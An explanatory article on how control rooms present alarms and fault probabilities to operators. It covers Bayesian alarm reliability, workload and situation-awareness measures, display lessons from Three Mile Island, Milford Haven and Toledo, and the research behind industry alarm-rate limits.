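# Showing Probabilities to Operators Under Time Pressure: Information Overload and Display Design in Control Rooms

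## What operators see, and what a probability tells them

In a control room, a few people look after a system they cannot watch directly, such as a refinery, a nuclear reactor or a spacecraft in orbit. Sensors send telemetry, a continuous stream of measurements, to computers that display it on screens. An operator watches the screens and decides what to do. In that sense, a storm forecaster and a nurse with a ward full of monitors are operators too. When something goes wrong, operators may have only minutes to act, and the screens show more than anyone can read in that time. Since at least the early 1990s, engineers have written software that estimates how likely each possible fault is, hoping to reduce how much operators have to read.

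### Inside a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a reactor console with four screens, three for plant readings and alarms and one for the emergency shutdown system alone. The displays form a hierarchy, with a menu at the top and mimics beneath it. Mimics are schematic drawings of pipes, pumps and valves that show the current readings. Older plants gave each sensor its own dial or lamp, which another NRC report describes as "one sensor - one indicator". A computer screen can combine several readings into one picture, but it shows only part of the plant at a time, so the operator has to search other displays for the rest.

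Alarms often have their own screen. GE Vernova, a reactor vendor, defines an alarm as a sound or light that signals a malfunction or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The alarm list shows these signals as lines of text. Control Global's *The Eye for Plant Operators' Eyes*, a trade-press article, puts the alarm screen at upper left with an overview of the process beside it. Procedures and diagnostic help go on the screens below, where the operator does the detailed work.

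Suppose the alarm list shows a new alarm for high temperature at a cooling pump. The operator opens the mimic diagram to see whether the valves around the pump are open. A trend graph, which plots a reading over the past minutes or hours, shows whether the temperature rose gradually, as it might with a worn bearing, or jumped suddenly, which may point to a broken sensor. The written procedure for a hot pump lists what to check and when to stop the pump. These steps are simple but take time, and the next alarm may arrive before the operator has finished.

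### Free to show, slow to read

Each extra reading on a display takes the operator effort to process, as Horvitz and Barry (2013) point out in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*. Decision theory's result that free information can only improve a choice assumes a perfect reasoner, who can always ignore it. Showing everything is still tempting, because a computer that already holds the telemetry can add a reading with almost no effort. The paper dates from 1995 and grew out of work on the Space Shuttle's propulsion displays. It draws on older laboratory psychology, in which people took in information largely one item after another, slowed down as the amount grew, and sped up when someone filtered out the irrelevant part. The best-known of these results is George Miller's 1956 finding that people can hold about five to nine items in mind at once. A 1965 study put the number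 at two in surroundings full of distraction.

Simulations that are closer to control-room work than memory experiments also show a limit on how much operators can handle. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report a simulation in which operators supervised missiles in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace of events was slow or fast, even though the operators did no manual steering.

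Information overload harms decisions in two ways. It delays them while the fault continues to do damage. For example, a Shuttle engine that keeps burning after a propellant failure may explode. Overload also means that an operator who cannot take in all the readings may settle on an explanation that fits only the few already read. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, causes both problems at once.

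In *Human Cognition and Information Display in C3I System Tasks*, a review of military command displays, Howell, Lane and Holden (1988) were wary of the obvious remedy for overload, which is to show less. Highlighting important items makes them easier to find but adds to what is on the screen. Hiding detail assumes that the designer knows what the operator will need at each moment, and they saw no reliable way to predict that. Letting the operator call up hidden detail helps, but it adds one more decision.

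### Digits against shapes

Display format also matters, and the better format depends on how much time operators have. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained twenty students to identify which of four states a simulated system was in from the values of four variables. Half saw the values as digits, and the other half saw a polygon whose shape depended on them. Only students who reached 90% accuracy in training went on to the timed test. The time limits were 100%, 50% and 25% of each student's average response time without a deadline, with a further half second to answer.

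| Time limit | Digits: accuracy | Digits: time on screen | Polygon: accuracy | Polygon: time on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 98% | no limit | 93% | no limit |
| 100% | 90% | 3.7 s | 81% | 1.8 s |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 s | 80% | 0.9 s |
| 25% | 58% | 0.9 s | 73% | 0.6 s |

Accuracy was higher with digits than with the polygon until the shortest time limit, where it fell by 30 points with digits and by 7 with the polygon. The polygon group's shortest interval, 0.6 seconds, was closer to a third of its usual time than to a quarter, which slightly favors the polygon. In a real emergency, however, everyone has the same amount of time, and the comparison looks different when both groups have equal time. With about 1.8 seconds, digit readers got 88% right and polygon readers 81%. With about 0.9 seconds, digit readers got 58% right and polygon readers 80%.

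When readings lay near the border between two states, the polygon group made many wrong identifications at every time limit. The digit group's accuracy hardly varied with how clear the case was until time ran very short. Under the shortest limit, more than half of all errors in both groups were failures to answer. Coury and Boulette recommend showing both formats together, since emergencies tend to be both rushed and ambiguous. They concede that the shortest condition was over quickly and that people might not have stayed as accurate for longer. The study used ten students per format and four variables on the screen, so the reversal is more instructive than the exact percentages.

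### How much to believe an alarm

Every plant has border cases like the students', because healthy and faulty machines produce overlapping readings. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, compare the problem to guessing from a height of 5 feet 6 inches whether someone is a man or a woman. In their experiment, each gauge averaged 3 when the system was normal and 4 when it was malfunctioning, with a standard deviation of 1.54. Anyone who treats every reading above 3.5 as a malfunction will miss 37% of malfunctions and raise a false alarm on 37% of normal readings. Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. Pooling four independent gauges of this kind reduces both errors to about 26%.

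Now take a far better detector on the cooling pump. It catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. The base rate, meaning how often a fault occurs before anyone looks at a reading, is one per 1,000 checks. When the alarm sounds it is tempting to conclude that a fault is 99% likely. Bayes' rule gives the correct figure:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(alarm)

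The vertical bar means "given". The chance of an alarm on any one check, P(alarm), counts both real and false alarms, so it is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01098. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 ÷ 0.01098, or about 9%.

In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. The other 99,900 checks are of a healthy pump, and 1% of them produce false alarms, which makes 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are therefore real. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value, and it depends on how often the pump develops faults as well as on the detector. On a worn pump that develops a fault once in 100 checks, half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

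The rise from 0.1% to 9% is still large. If a second, equally accurate detector also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to about 91%. Independence is a strong assumption in a plant, where two detectors may share a sensor or a power supply. Software can apply Bayes' rule to many readings and possible faults to produce a probabilistic diagnosis, a list of faults with a probability for each.

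### From a probability to an action

The right action depends on the cost of each mistake as well as the probability of a fault. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that stopping a pump costs $20,000 in lost production, whether or not it is faulty. Keeping it running costs nothing if it is healthy and $1 million if it is faulty. At a 9% probability of a fault, keeping it running has an expected cost of $90,000, so the operator should stop it, even though ten alarms in eleven are false. Stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the probability is above 2%. If stopping cost $200,000, that threshold would be 20%, and the operator should keep the pump running after the same alarm.

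Horvitz and Barry add time to the calculation. They write the expected utility of taking action A after a delay t as

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

where the sum runs over the possible states H of the system, p(H | E) is the probability of each state given the evidence E, and u is the value of the outcome. Suppose that a faulty pump does $80,000 of damage for every minute it runs, and that the operator could learn for certain whether it is faulty by reading more screens first. One minute of reading brings the expected cost down to 9% of $100,000, or $9,000, which beats stopping at once for $20,000. Five minutes brings it to 9% of $420,000, nearly $38,000. Past about two and a half minutes the extra certainty costs more than it saves, and the software that Horvitz and Barry helped build for Mission Control tries to choose what to show with that trade in view.

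All of this assumes that operators can trust the stated probability. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the software showed a 1% chance of a cooling pump fault when the true figure was 9%, the stated probability would fall below the break-even point, and the operator would keep running when stopping was better. Calibration takes a long time to check when faults are rare. This detector would need about 9,000 checks to produce 100 alarms, and even if 9% were exactly right, anything from three to fifteen of those alarms might be real. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a program that gave every check a 0.1% chance of a fault, whatever the readings, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to operators.

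### Readings, alarms, probabilities and recommendations

The pump's display could show the operator the raw readings, an alarm, the 9% figure or advice to stop the pump. These differ in how much of the reasoning the machine has done. Cummings and colleagues describe a scheme by Parasuraman and others that divides such work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Raw readings help only with acquisition. An alarm and a probability both come from analysis, but an alarm also includes a judgement about how serious a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, which a designer made in advance when setting the alarm threshold. A probability leaves that judgement to the operator, who may know that a spare pump is standing by. With a recommendation, the machine also selects an action. A decision support system offers the diagnosis, the recommendation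 or both, and leaves the decision to the operator.

The evidence on whether more automation helps operators is mixed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation was associated with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse recovery when the automation failed. One danger is over-reliance, which means following advice without checking it.

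### Judging a display

Researchers therefore judge a display by more than one measure. The most direct is whether operators decide well and quickly. In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true fault and can score each answer, as Coury and Boulette did. Outside the simulator, a good decision can look wrong afterwards. An operator who stops the pump at 9% will usually find it healthy, even though stopping was the better choice.

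Researchers usually measure workload, the mental effort and time pressure of a task, with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, typically from 0 to 100. A typical item, as worded in *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of infusion pumps, is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" In the original version, each person also compares all fifteen pairs of these dimensions and picks the one in each pair that matters more to workload. These choices determine how much weight each rating gets. Many researchers now skip this step and take a plain average. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version is more informative. Hart, who helped devise the index, found 29 studies comparing the two versions, with mixed results, and concluded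 in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) that "you can take your pick".

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* gathered 19 studies of a simulated multitasking test and found average workload scores of about 25 for easy versions and 63 for hard ones. There is no agreed score at which workload becomes too high. Hart also notes that performance may not reflect workload, since people may do well while under severe strain, and dull monitoring can be surprisingly tiring.

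Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. The standard way to measure it is to freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment and ask the operator questions with checkable answers, such as which pump is hot and whether the tank will overflow. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews of such methods. The best-known freeze technique detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Treating these detections as successes assumes that the expected differences were real. Another technique, which questions operators while they work, detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, possibly in part because operators can look up the answer or delay replying until they are less busy.

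Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but much less convincing. In most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, self-ratings had no significant correlation with answers to factual questions, and they seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. Eye tracking runs continuously, but it mainly records what an operator looked at rather than what the operator understood. A workload score can't replace any of these measures, because some studies in Hart's survey found a positive correlation between workload and situation awareness, some found a negative one, and some found none.

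## Three Mile Island and the display of a few key safety readings

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat. Over the next few hours, much of the core was left uncovered by water and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the emergency cooling system would have prevented the damage if the operators had left it running. They turned it down because of their instrument readings and the dangers they had learned to avoid.

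### The valve and the water level

In this kind of reactor, water carries heat away from the core. High pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch, keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintains the pressure. It usually holds about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. When the pumps stopped, pressure rose and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. The valve failed to close when pressure fell, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

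A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The plant's owners had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they did not know there was a leak.

Heat in the pipe beyond the relief valve might have revealed the leak. The plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve if that pipe went above 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks and nobody had closed the valve, so for this crew a hot pipe was normal and only weak evidence of anything new. The operators also lacked adequate information about how hot the pipe would get if the relief valve opened.

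The most damaging reading was the water level in the pressurizer. In normal operation, a high level there means the whole cooling system has plenty of water. But this leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water from the rest of the system flowed up toward it. As pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. So the level rose while the system was losing water.

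The operators had learned in training to keep the pressurizer from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because they would then lose the steam cushion that controls the pressure. The emergency system had started automatically and was pumping in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. When the operators saw the level in the pressurizer rise, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

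Two other readings, the coolant's pressure and temperature, contradicted the water level reading. The panel showed both, but nothing showed directly that together they meant boiling. Water boils at about 647°F at the reactor's normal operating pressure and at about 545°F at 1,000 pounds per square inch, so water at 580°F is liquid at normal pressure but boils at the lower one. To recognize boiling, an operator had to read two gauges and compare them with a table or a remembered figure during an alarm flood.

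### More than 100 alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A printer that recorded the alarms in order might have helped the operators reconstruct events, but it fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

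At Three Mile Island, a single button silenced every alarm but also stopped all the lights from flashing, according to *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a later study for the NRC by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000). Operators who silenced the alarms therefore lost the flashing that distinguished new alarms from old ones.

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) give the fullest account of the control room in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, which the NRC commissioned. They built a full-size model of the panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The alarms were not color-coded or ordered by priority. Operators had made 800 changes to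 the labels, evidently because the originals were not clear enough. The displays on the panels for the coolant system, the pressurizer and the steam side of the plant failed 91% of the applicable design criteria.

### Display, training or procedures

Both inquiries faulted the control room, the training and the procedures, but they described the operators' role differently. The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, and treated the other faults as reasons for that action. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors were not due to deficient operators. They still said they fully agreed with the Commission, and the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

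Training at the plant met the government's standards, yet operators spent only 5% of it on simulators. The simulator they used could not reproduce the conditions of the accident, and the courses did not prepare them for two independent failures at once. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

An earlier incident suggests that a better panel would not have been enough. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while pressure fell. The operators drew the same wrong conclusion from the level as those at Three Mile Island later did, and they too interfered with the emergency cooling. They did no serious harm, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Thirteen months before the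 accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but none went out.

The investigators also disagreed about whether the plant had lacked data or had failed to display it. The Commission found that several instruments had gone off their scales, depriving operators of important evidence. One of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, wrote in a separate statement that the sensors had covered a wide enough range for a diagnosis. In his view, the panels displayed only part of that range, and some of it badly. If Pigford was right, much of the remedy was to display existing measurements better.

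### Five functions on one screen

After the accident, the NRC required plants to display the actual position of relief valves and to install a meter showing how close the coolant was to boiling. It also required a safety parameter display system, which groups a few readings that show whether the plant is safe. The NRC's 1982 requirements listed five functions the display had to cover and let each plant's owner choose the exact readings.

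| Safety function | Typical readings |
|---|---|
| Control of the nuclear reaction | Neutron levels in the core |
| Cooling of the core | Coolant temperature, margin to boiling, water level in the steam generators |
| Integrity of the cooling system | Coolant pressure, pressurizer level |
| Control of radioactivity | Radiation in the steam lines and the exhaust stack |
| State of the containment building | Pressure, radiation and hydrogen inside the building |

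The display had to run continuously in a place convenient for the operators and let them judge the plant's safety quickly and reliably. Because it supplemented the existing instruments, the NRC did not hold it to the standards for emergency equipment, and operators had to train both with and without it.

At Three Mile Island, a safety parameter display could have shown the operators that the coolant was boiling, but they would still have had to find the stuck valve themselves. Such a display does not offer a probabilistic diagnosis, unlike the software that later ranked faults for Mission Control. Knowing that the coolant was boiling might have been enough to save the core, because the Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have done so even with the valve open. The operators could have taken the right action without knowing the cause, though they would have needed to find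 it afterwards to stop the leak.

The usefulness of such a display also depends on which readings it shows. At Three Mile Island, a screen that showed the pressurizer level prominently, without the coolant's margin to boiling beside it, would have shown operators the same misleading evidence more clearly.

### Simulator tests of simpler alarm displays

Simulator tests have given only weak evidence that condensing the plant's state helps operators. The tests that O'Hara and colleagues review examined alarm displays, which share the aim of a safety parameter display but differ from it. In 1982 researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, a laboratory in Norway, asked students to identify faults from still screens. Filtering out less important alarms made the students more accurate on some faults. Adding an overview of the plant to the filtered list made no difference.

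A more realistic Halden experiment in 1985 had less success. Seven crews of two operators worked through 12 simulated scenarios with a full list of alarms, a list cut by about half, or a shortened list combined with diagrams of the plant. Diagnosis, checks and actions did not differ significantly between the three displays. Crews detected problems faster with text than with the diagrams, which were slow to navigate. They detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and none of the displays prevented that drop. The experiment changed the filtering and the format together, so it cannot separate their effects.

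With a Japanese system that ranked alarms by color, nine crews of three identified the first fault no faster than without it, but they found a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. This suggests that the ranking made them less fixed on their first explanation. That matters because the crew at Three Mile Island held to a wrong explanation for more than two hours.

### The NRC's test of alarm systems

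O'Hara and colleagues set out to separate the features that earlier experiments had mixed together. Six two-person crews of professional operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland each handled 16 disturbances in the full control-room simulator at Halden, for 96 runs in all. Half of the disturbances were fairly simple and half were complex. They included a small coolant leak, a burst steam generator tube and the loss of the main transformer in a snowstorm.

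The crews used three kinds of display. The first gave each alarm a fixed tile that lit up, with about 1,400 alarms spread over eight screens. The second kept tiles for the important alarms and listed the rest as messages. The third combined messages with alarms built into the plant diagrams.

Software also filtered the alarms at two strengths. The milder filter removed nuisance alarms, such as those that only reported a component's status or had no meaning in the plant's current mode, and left about half of the alarms. The stronger filter also removed redundant alarms, such as "low flow" after the alarm for a stopped pump, and left about a quarter. In some runs the filtered-out alarms stayed hidden until an operator asked for them, and in others they appeared on a separate, lower-priority list.

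Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The researchers scored the state of the plant by comparing five readings in each scenario with the values the best response would have produced. No feature of the alarm system had a significant effect on this score, even at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The researchers also scored the crews' actions, measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, and froze the simulation to test situation awareness. These measures showed a few modest effects, most of which depended on the scenario's complexity.

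The operators saw large differences. All twelve ranked the unfiltered alarms last, and ten ranked the strongest filter first. Eight preferred the mixture of tiles and messages. Ten preferred hiding the filtered alarms to showing them on a separate list, which they thought could distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list. When message lists grew long, many operators switched to the tiles. Several worried that heavy filtering might remove something important, and one said his preference assumed the logic was 100% correct.

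O'Hara and colleagues argue that performance hardly changed because all the alarm systems were well designed and the operators had other good sources of information. One operator said he stopped using the alarms as soon as he understood the disturbance and turned to the plant diagrams. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since no crew worked without alarms or in an older control room. With only six crews, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. It gives little reason to think the alarms at Three Mile Island were harmless, because none of the displays tested in the study was nearly as bad as those at the plant.

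The results therefore support filtering mainly because operators want it and did not seem to lose anything they needed. The study could not establish how much filtering is enough to improve performance. The process industries later adopted a different approach, which was to limit the rate of alarms. *Advanced Alarm Systems* (Brown, O'Hara and Higgins, 2000) describes how the NRC drew on its research into alarm design when it revised its guidance for reviewing alarm systems.

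### Look-alike names on digital screens

Digital control rooms have replaced many of the crowded panels, but operators can still confuse one label with another. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked six graduate students with training in plant operation to check readings in a simulator. The students made 22 errors in 518 tasks (4.2%). In six of these, the largest group, they confused similar names, codes or windows, such as "Nuclear Island Auxiliary" for "Nuclear Island" or window "0 KBE DW101" with "0 KBE DW001". Other errors included clicking the wrong button, copying a value incorrectly and giving up after a long search.

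The researchers deliberately introduced these similarities, basing them on problems in real plants. They did not run the same tasks with clearer names, so the experiment does not show how many errors better labels would have prevented. None of the six students was a licensed operator, and two of them made half the errors. The tasks were routine checks rather than emergencies, so the error rate is weak evidence of how a professional crew would perform under pressure.

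Xiao and colleagues also examined 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Interface problems contributed to 22 of them (37%). Of those 22 events, 19 also involved a faulty procedure or a failure to follow one, compared with 27 of the other 37. The odds of a procedural problem were 2.35 times as high when the interface was also at fault. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 9.68, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none, and do not establish their conclusion that poor interfaces amplify procedural errors. The reports also leave out confusions that operators noticed and corrected in time, so they cannot be used to determine how often look-alike labels mislead people.

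## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and limits on alarm rates

On Sunday 24 July 1994, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries. More people would have been nearby on a working day. The accident became the standard example in arguments for limiting how many alarms an operator receives.

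### The shut valve

A thunderstorm that morning disrupted several parts of the refinery, and lightning started a fire in one of them. Staff shut down most of the site but kept the cracking unit running, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. Liquid flowed into one of the unit's vessels but could not leave because the outlet control valve was shut. The control system indicated that the valve was open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Operators at Three Mile Island had also been misled about the position of a valve.

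Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off surplus gas. A drum there catches liquid before it reaches the flame. The refinery had modified the equipment that emptied this drum without assessing the consequences, and the drum overfilled. Liquid then entered an outlet pipe not built for it, and the pipe broke about five hours after the storm.

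In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery had set 87% of the unit's alarms to high priority. If the same share of those 275 alarms were high priority, an operator who ignored all the lower-priority ones would still have faced about 240.

The screens also lacked an overview of the process. HSE's investigators wanted such overviews to include a balance of the material entering and leaving. If 100 tonnes an hour flow into a vessel and 40 flow out, the vessel is gaining a tonne a minute, whatever the valve indicator shows. At Milford Haven the operators would have had to piece together that comparison from separate screens while alarms kept arriving.

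Alarms were one of several causes HSE identified, along with poor maintenance and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The investigators concluded that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, but nobody can know whether the operators would have found the shut valve in time with fewer alarms.

### Which alarms deserve to exist

Adding an alarm to a computerized control system costs almost nothing, so alarms accumulate. Keeping them in check is called alarm management, and it has two main reference documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

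The work starts with a review of every alarm, known as rationalization. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) describes how engineers record the reading that triggers each alarm, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how urgent it is. A signal that needs no response from the operator should not be an alarm. High temperature at a cooling pump qualifies because the operator can stop the pump, but a message that the pump has started as planned belongs in a log.

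Engineers usually base alarm priorities on how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 5% of alarms the highest of three priorities and about 80% the lowest, nearly the reverse of the pattern at Milford Haven.

Prioritizing alarms can still fail when there are too many of them, as happened in September 2022 at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers drained some of it onto the ground, where the vapor ignited and killed two of them. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the alarms in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. and was color-coded and correctly marked as high priority. An operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17. The console received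 55 alarms in those seven minutes.

### Silencing repeats and consequences

Two simple settings stop an alarm from repeating. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the reading has moved well clear of the limit. With a limit of 80% and a deadband of two points, a tank level wavering between 79% and 81% produces one alarm instead of dozens, because the alarm does not reset until the level falls below 78%. A delay timer waits a few seconds before sounding or clearing an alarm, so brief spikes do not trigger one.

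Software can also suppress alarms that follow from another alarm or are irrelevant in the plant's current state, as the filters in the Halden reactor tests did. Finally, operators can "shelve" an alarm they already know about, which removes it from the list for a limited time.

All of these methods risk hiding useful information. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha, and the tower later overflowed toward the fuel gas drum. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, which at one point sounded 22 times in a minute, indicated high flow into that drum. It was a clue to where the liquid was coming from, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Ranking the alarms by frequency and switching off the top one would have removed the best clue among them. A deadband or timer might have kept the clue and reduced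 the repetition.

CSB's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that fuller use of deadbands and timers would have made the alarm flood manageable and allowed the operators to stop the naphtha. The console received 765 alarms from 203 sources in those 75 minutes. Even if each source had sounded only once, the operators would have received an average of 27 alarms every ten minutes. Reducing the flood further would have required suppressing the alarms that followed from others, or shutting the unit down, which CSB also thought would probably have helped.

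### The limits and how to apply them

The last step is to measure how many alarms reach each operator. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 appeared in November 2024, and the latest edition of ISA-18.2 dates from 2016. Their main limits are as follows.

| Measure, per operator | Limit | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | 1 alarm per 10 minutes | EEMUA 191 |
| Rate after a major upset | 10 alarms in 10 minutes | EEMUA 191 |
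| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | ISA-18.2 |
| Time spent in flood | Less than about 1%, over at least 30 days | ISA-18.2 |

EEMUA also grades alarm rates after an upset. In the wording CSB quotes, which predates the fourth edition, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is "hard to cope with", and more than 100 is "very likely to lead to the operator abandoning use of the system". The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds the rule that a flood ends when the rate falls below five alarms in ten minutes.

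For example, an hour's alarm log from a console with two operators might contain 96 alarms, with 2, 4, 50, 30, 8 and 2 in the six ten-minute periods. Dividing by two gives each operator 1, 2, 25, 15, 4 and 1. The average of 8 per operator per ten minutes is below the flood threshold, but the third and fourth periods both exceed it. Under IChemE's rule, they count as a single flood that lasts 20 minutes, brings each operator 40 alarms and peaks at 25 in ten minutes.

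Two choices in this calculation make the plant look better. Dividing by two assumes that the operators split the alarms between them. If both have to look at every alarm, each faces 50 in the worst period. Fixed ten-minute periods can also split a burst, so that nine alarms just before the hour and nine just after it never count as a flood. Even when the alarms are divided between two operators, the rate at Milford Haven was 125 alarms per operator per ten minutes, well into EEMUA's worst category.

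### Seven hours of flood within the target

A monthly average can hide a disaster. CSB points out that one percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the ISA-18.2 target even if one operator spent nearly a whole shift in an alarm flood. The Toledo console had met ISA's targets in most months of 2022. On the day of the fire, it received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, an average of nearly 52 every ten minutes. It received fewer than ten alarms in only two of the 72 ten-minute periods.

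EEMUA's measure of upsets is sharper, but it can also understate a severe one. It averages the alarm counts from the worst ten minutes of each day over a month, as Nicolson (2014) explained in *EEMUA 191* when the third edition came out. Toledo's last shift before the fire had 281 alarms in its worst ten minutes. If the other 29 days of the month had each peaked at 3, the average would be only about 12, slightly above the limit of 10. Nicolson also describes charts that plot each day separately, on which such a day would stand out.

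CSB therefore asked ISA to set targets for individual alarm floods, covering their number, length, alarm count and peak rate. ISA-18.2 recommends recording these figures but sets no limits for them. By May 2025, ISA had agreed to add limits in a new edition, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The Toledo refinery already reviews floods daily as well as monthly, and tracks each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

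### Why ten?

The limit of ten seems to have come from industry experience rather than from an experiment. EEMUA describes its guide as the work of alarm specialists at hazardous sites, informed by real events. One alarm a minute is also a natural guess at how fast someone can read an alarm, check a trend and act. David Strobhar, who founded the Center for Operator Performance, a research group in Ohio, thought the limit was reasonable but wondered why it was ten.

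His center and Craig Harvey of Louisiana State University tested it on students, as Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports. The students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Performance was about the same up to 10, but at 20 the alarms began to queue. This is reasonable support for a limit between 10 and 20, though the experiment tested no rate in between. It is weak evidence about real floods, because the sessions lasted only ten minutes, whereas the flood at Toledo lasted nearly 12 hours. Experienced operators may also differ from students, since they may recognize a familiar group of alarms at a glance or need much longer to deal with a serious one.

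A second experiment came closer to a real emergency. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Applied Ergonomics, 2022) tested 11 working operators in a detailed simulation of an ethylene plant. The researchers described the method more fully in *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021). In every scenario, a refrigeration compressor failed and the operator had to isolate the plant. During this work, a valve stayed open after the operator tried to close it, but the display showed it as closed. The operator had to discover this fault, which was the reverse of the one at Milford Haven.

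Each operator went through four scenarios in random order, each with a different faulty valve. In two of them the plant produced about 250 alarms. In the other two, software that adjusted the alarms to the state of the plant cut them to about five. In one scenario of each pair, a program carried out most of the shutdown, reducing the operator's own control moves from about 120 to eight.

Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas in both conditions. The researchers measured this gas from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so a much quicker diagnosis should have reduced it. The program that took over the routine steps reduced both the amount of gas burned and the operators' workload.

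The researchers nonetheless concluded that both techniques improve the performance of the system. Their results support that for the automation, but for the alarms they support only a lighter workload. Similarly, O'Hara and colleagues found that reactor crews strongly preferred filtered alarms but performed about equally well without them. This experiment's eleven operators were too few to rule out a moderate benefit. They also knew in advance that a valve would fail, which gave them a reason to look for it that the Milford Haven crew lacked. An alarm flood may do most of its damage when nobody suspects a second fault, and this experiment could not test that.

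The comparison between 250 alarms and five doesn't show what rate is safe either. The scenarios lasted from 10 to 45 minutes, so 250 alarms meant at least 55 every ten minutes, far above any recommended rate. The operators' experiment is the better test of whether fewer alarms lead to better decisions, but the students' experiment is still the more direct test of the ten-alarm limit.

### Two million alarms a month

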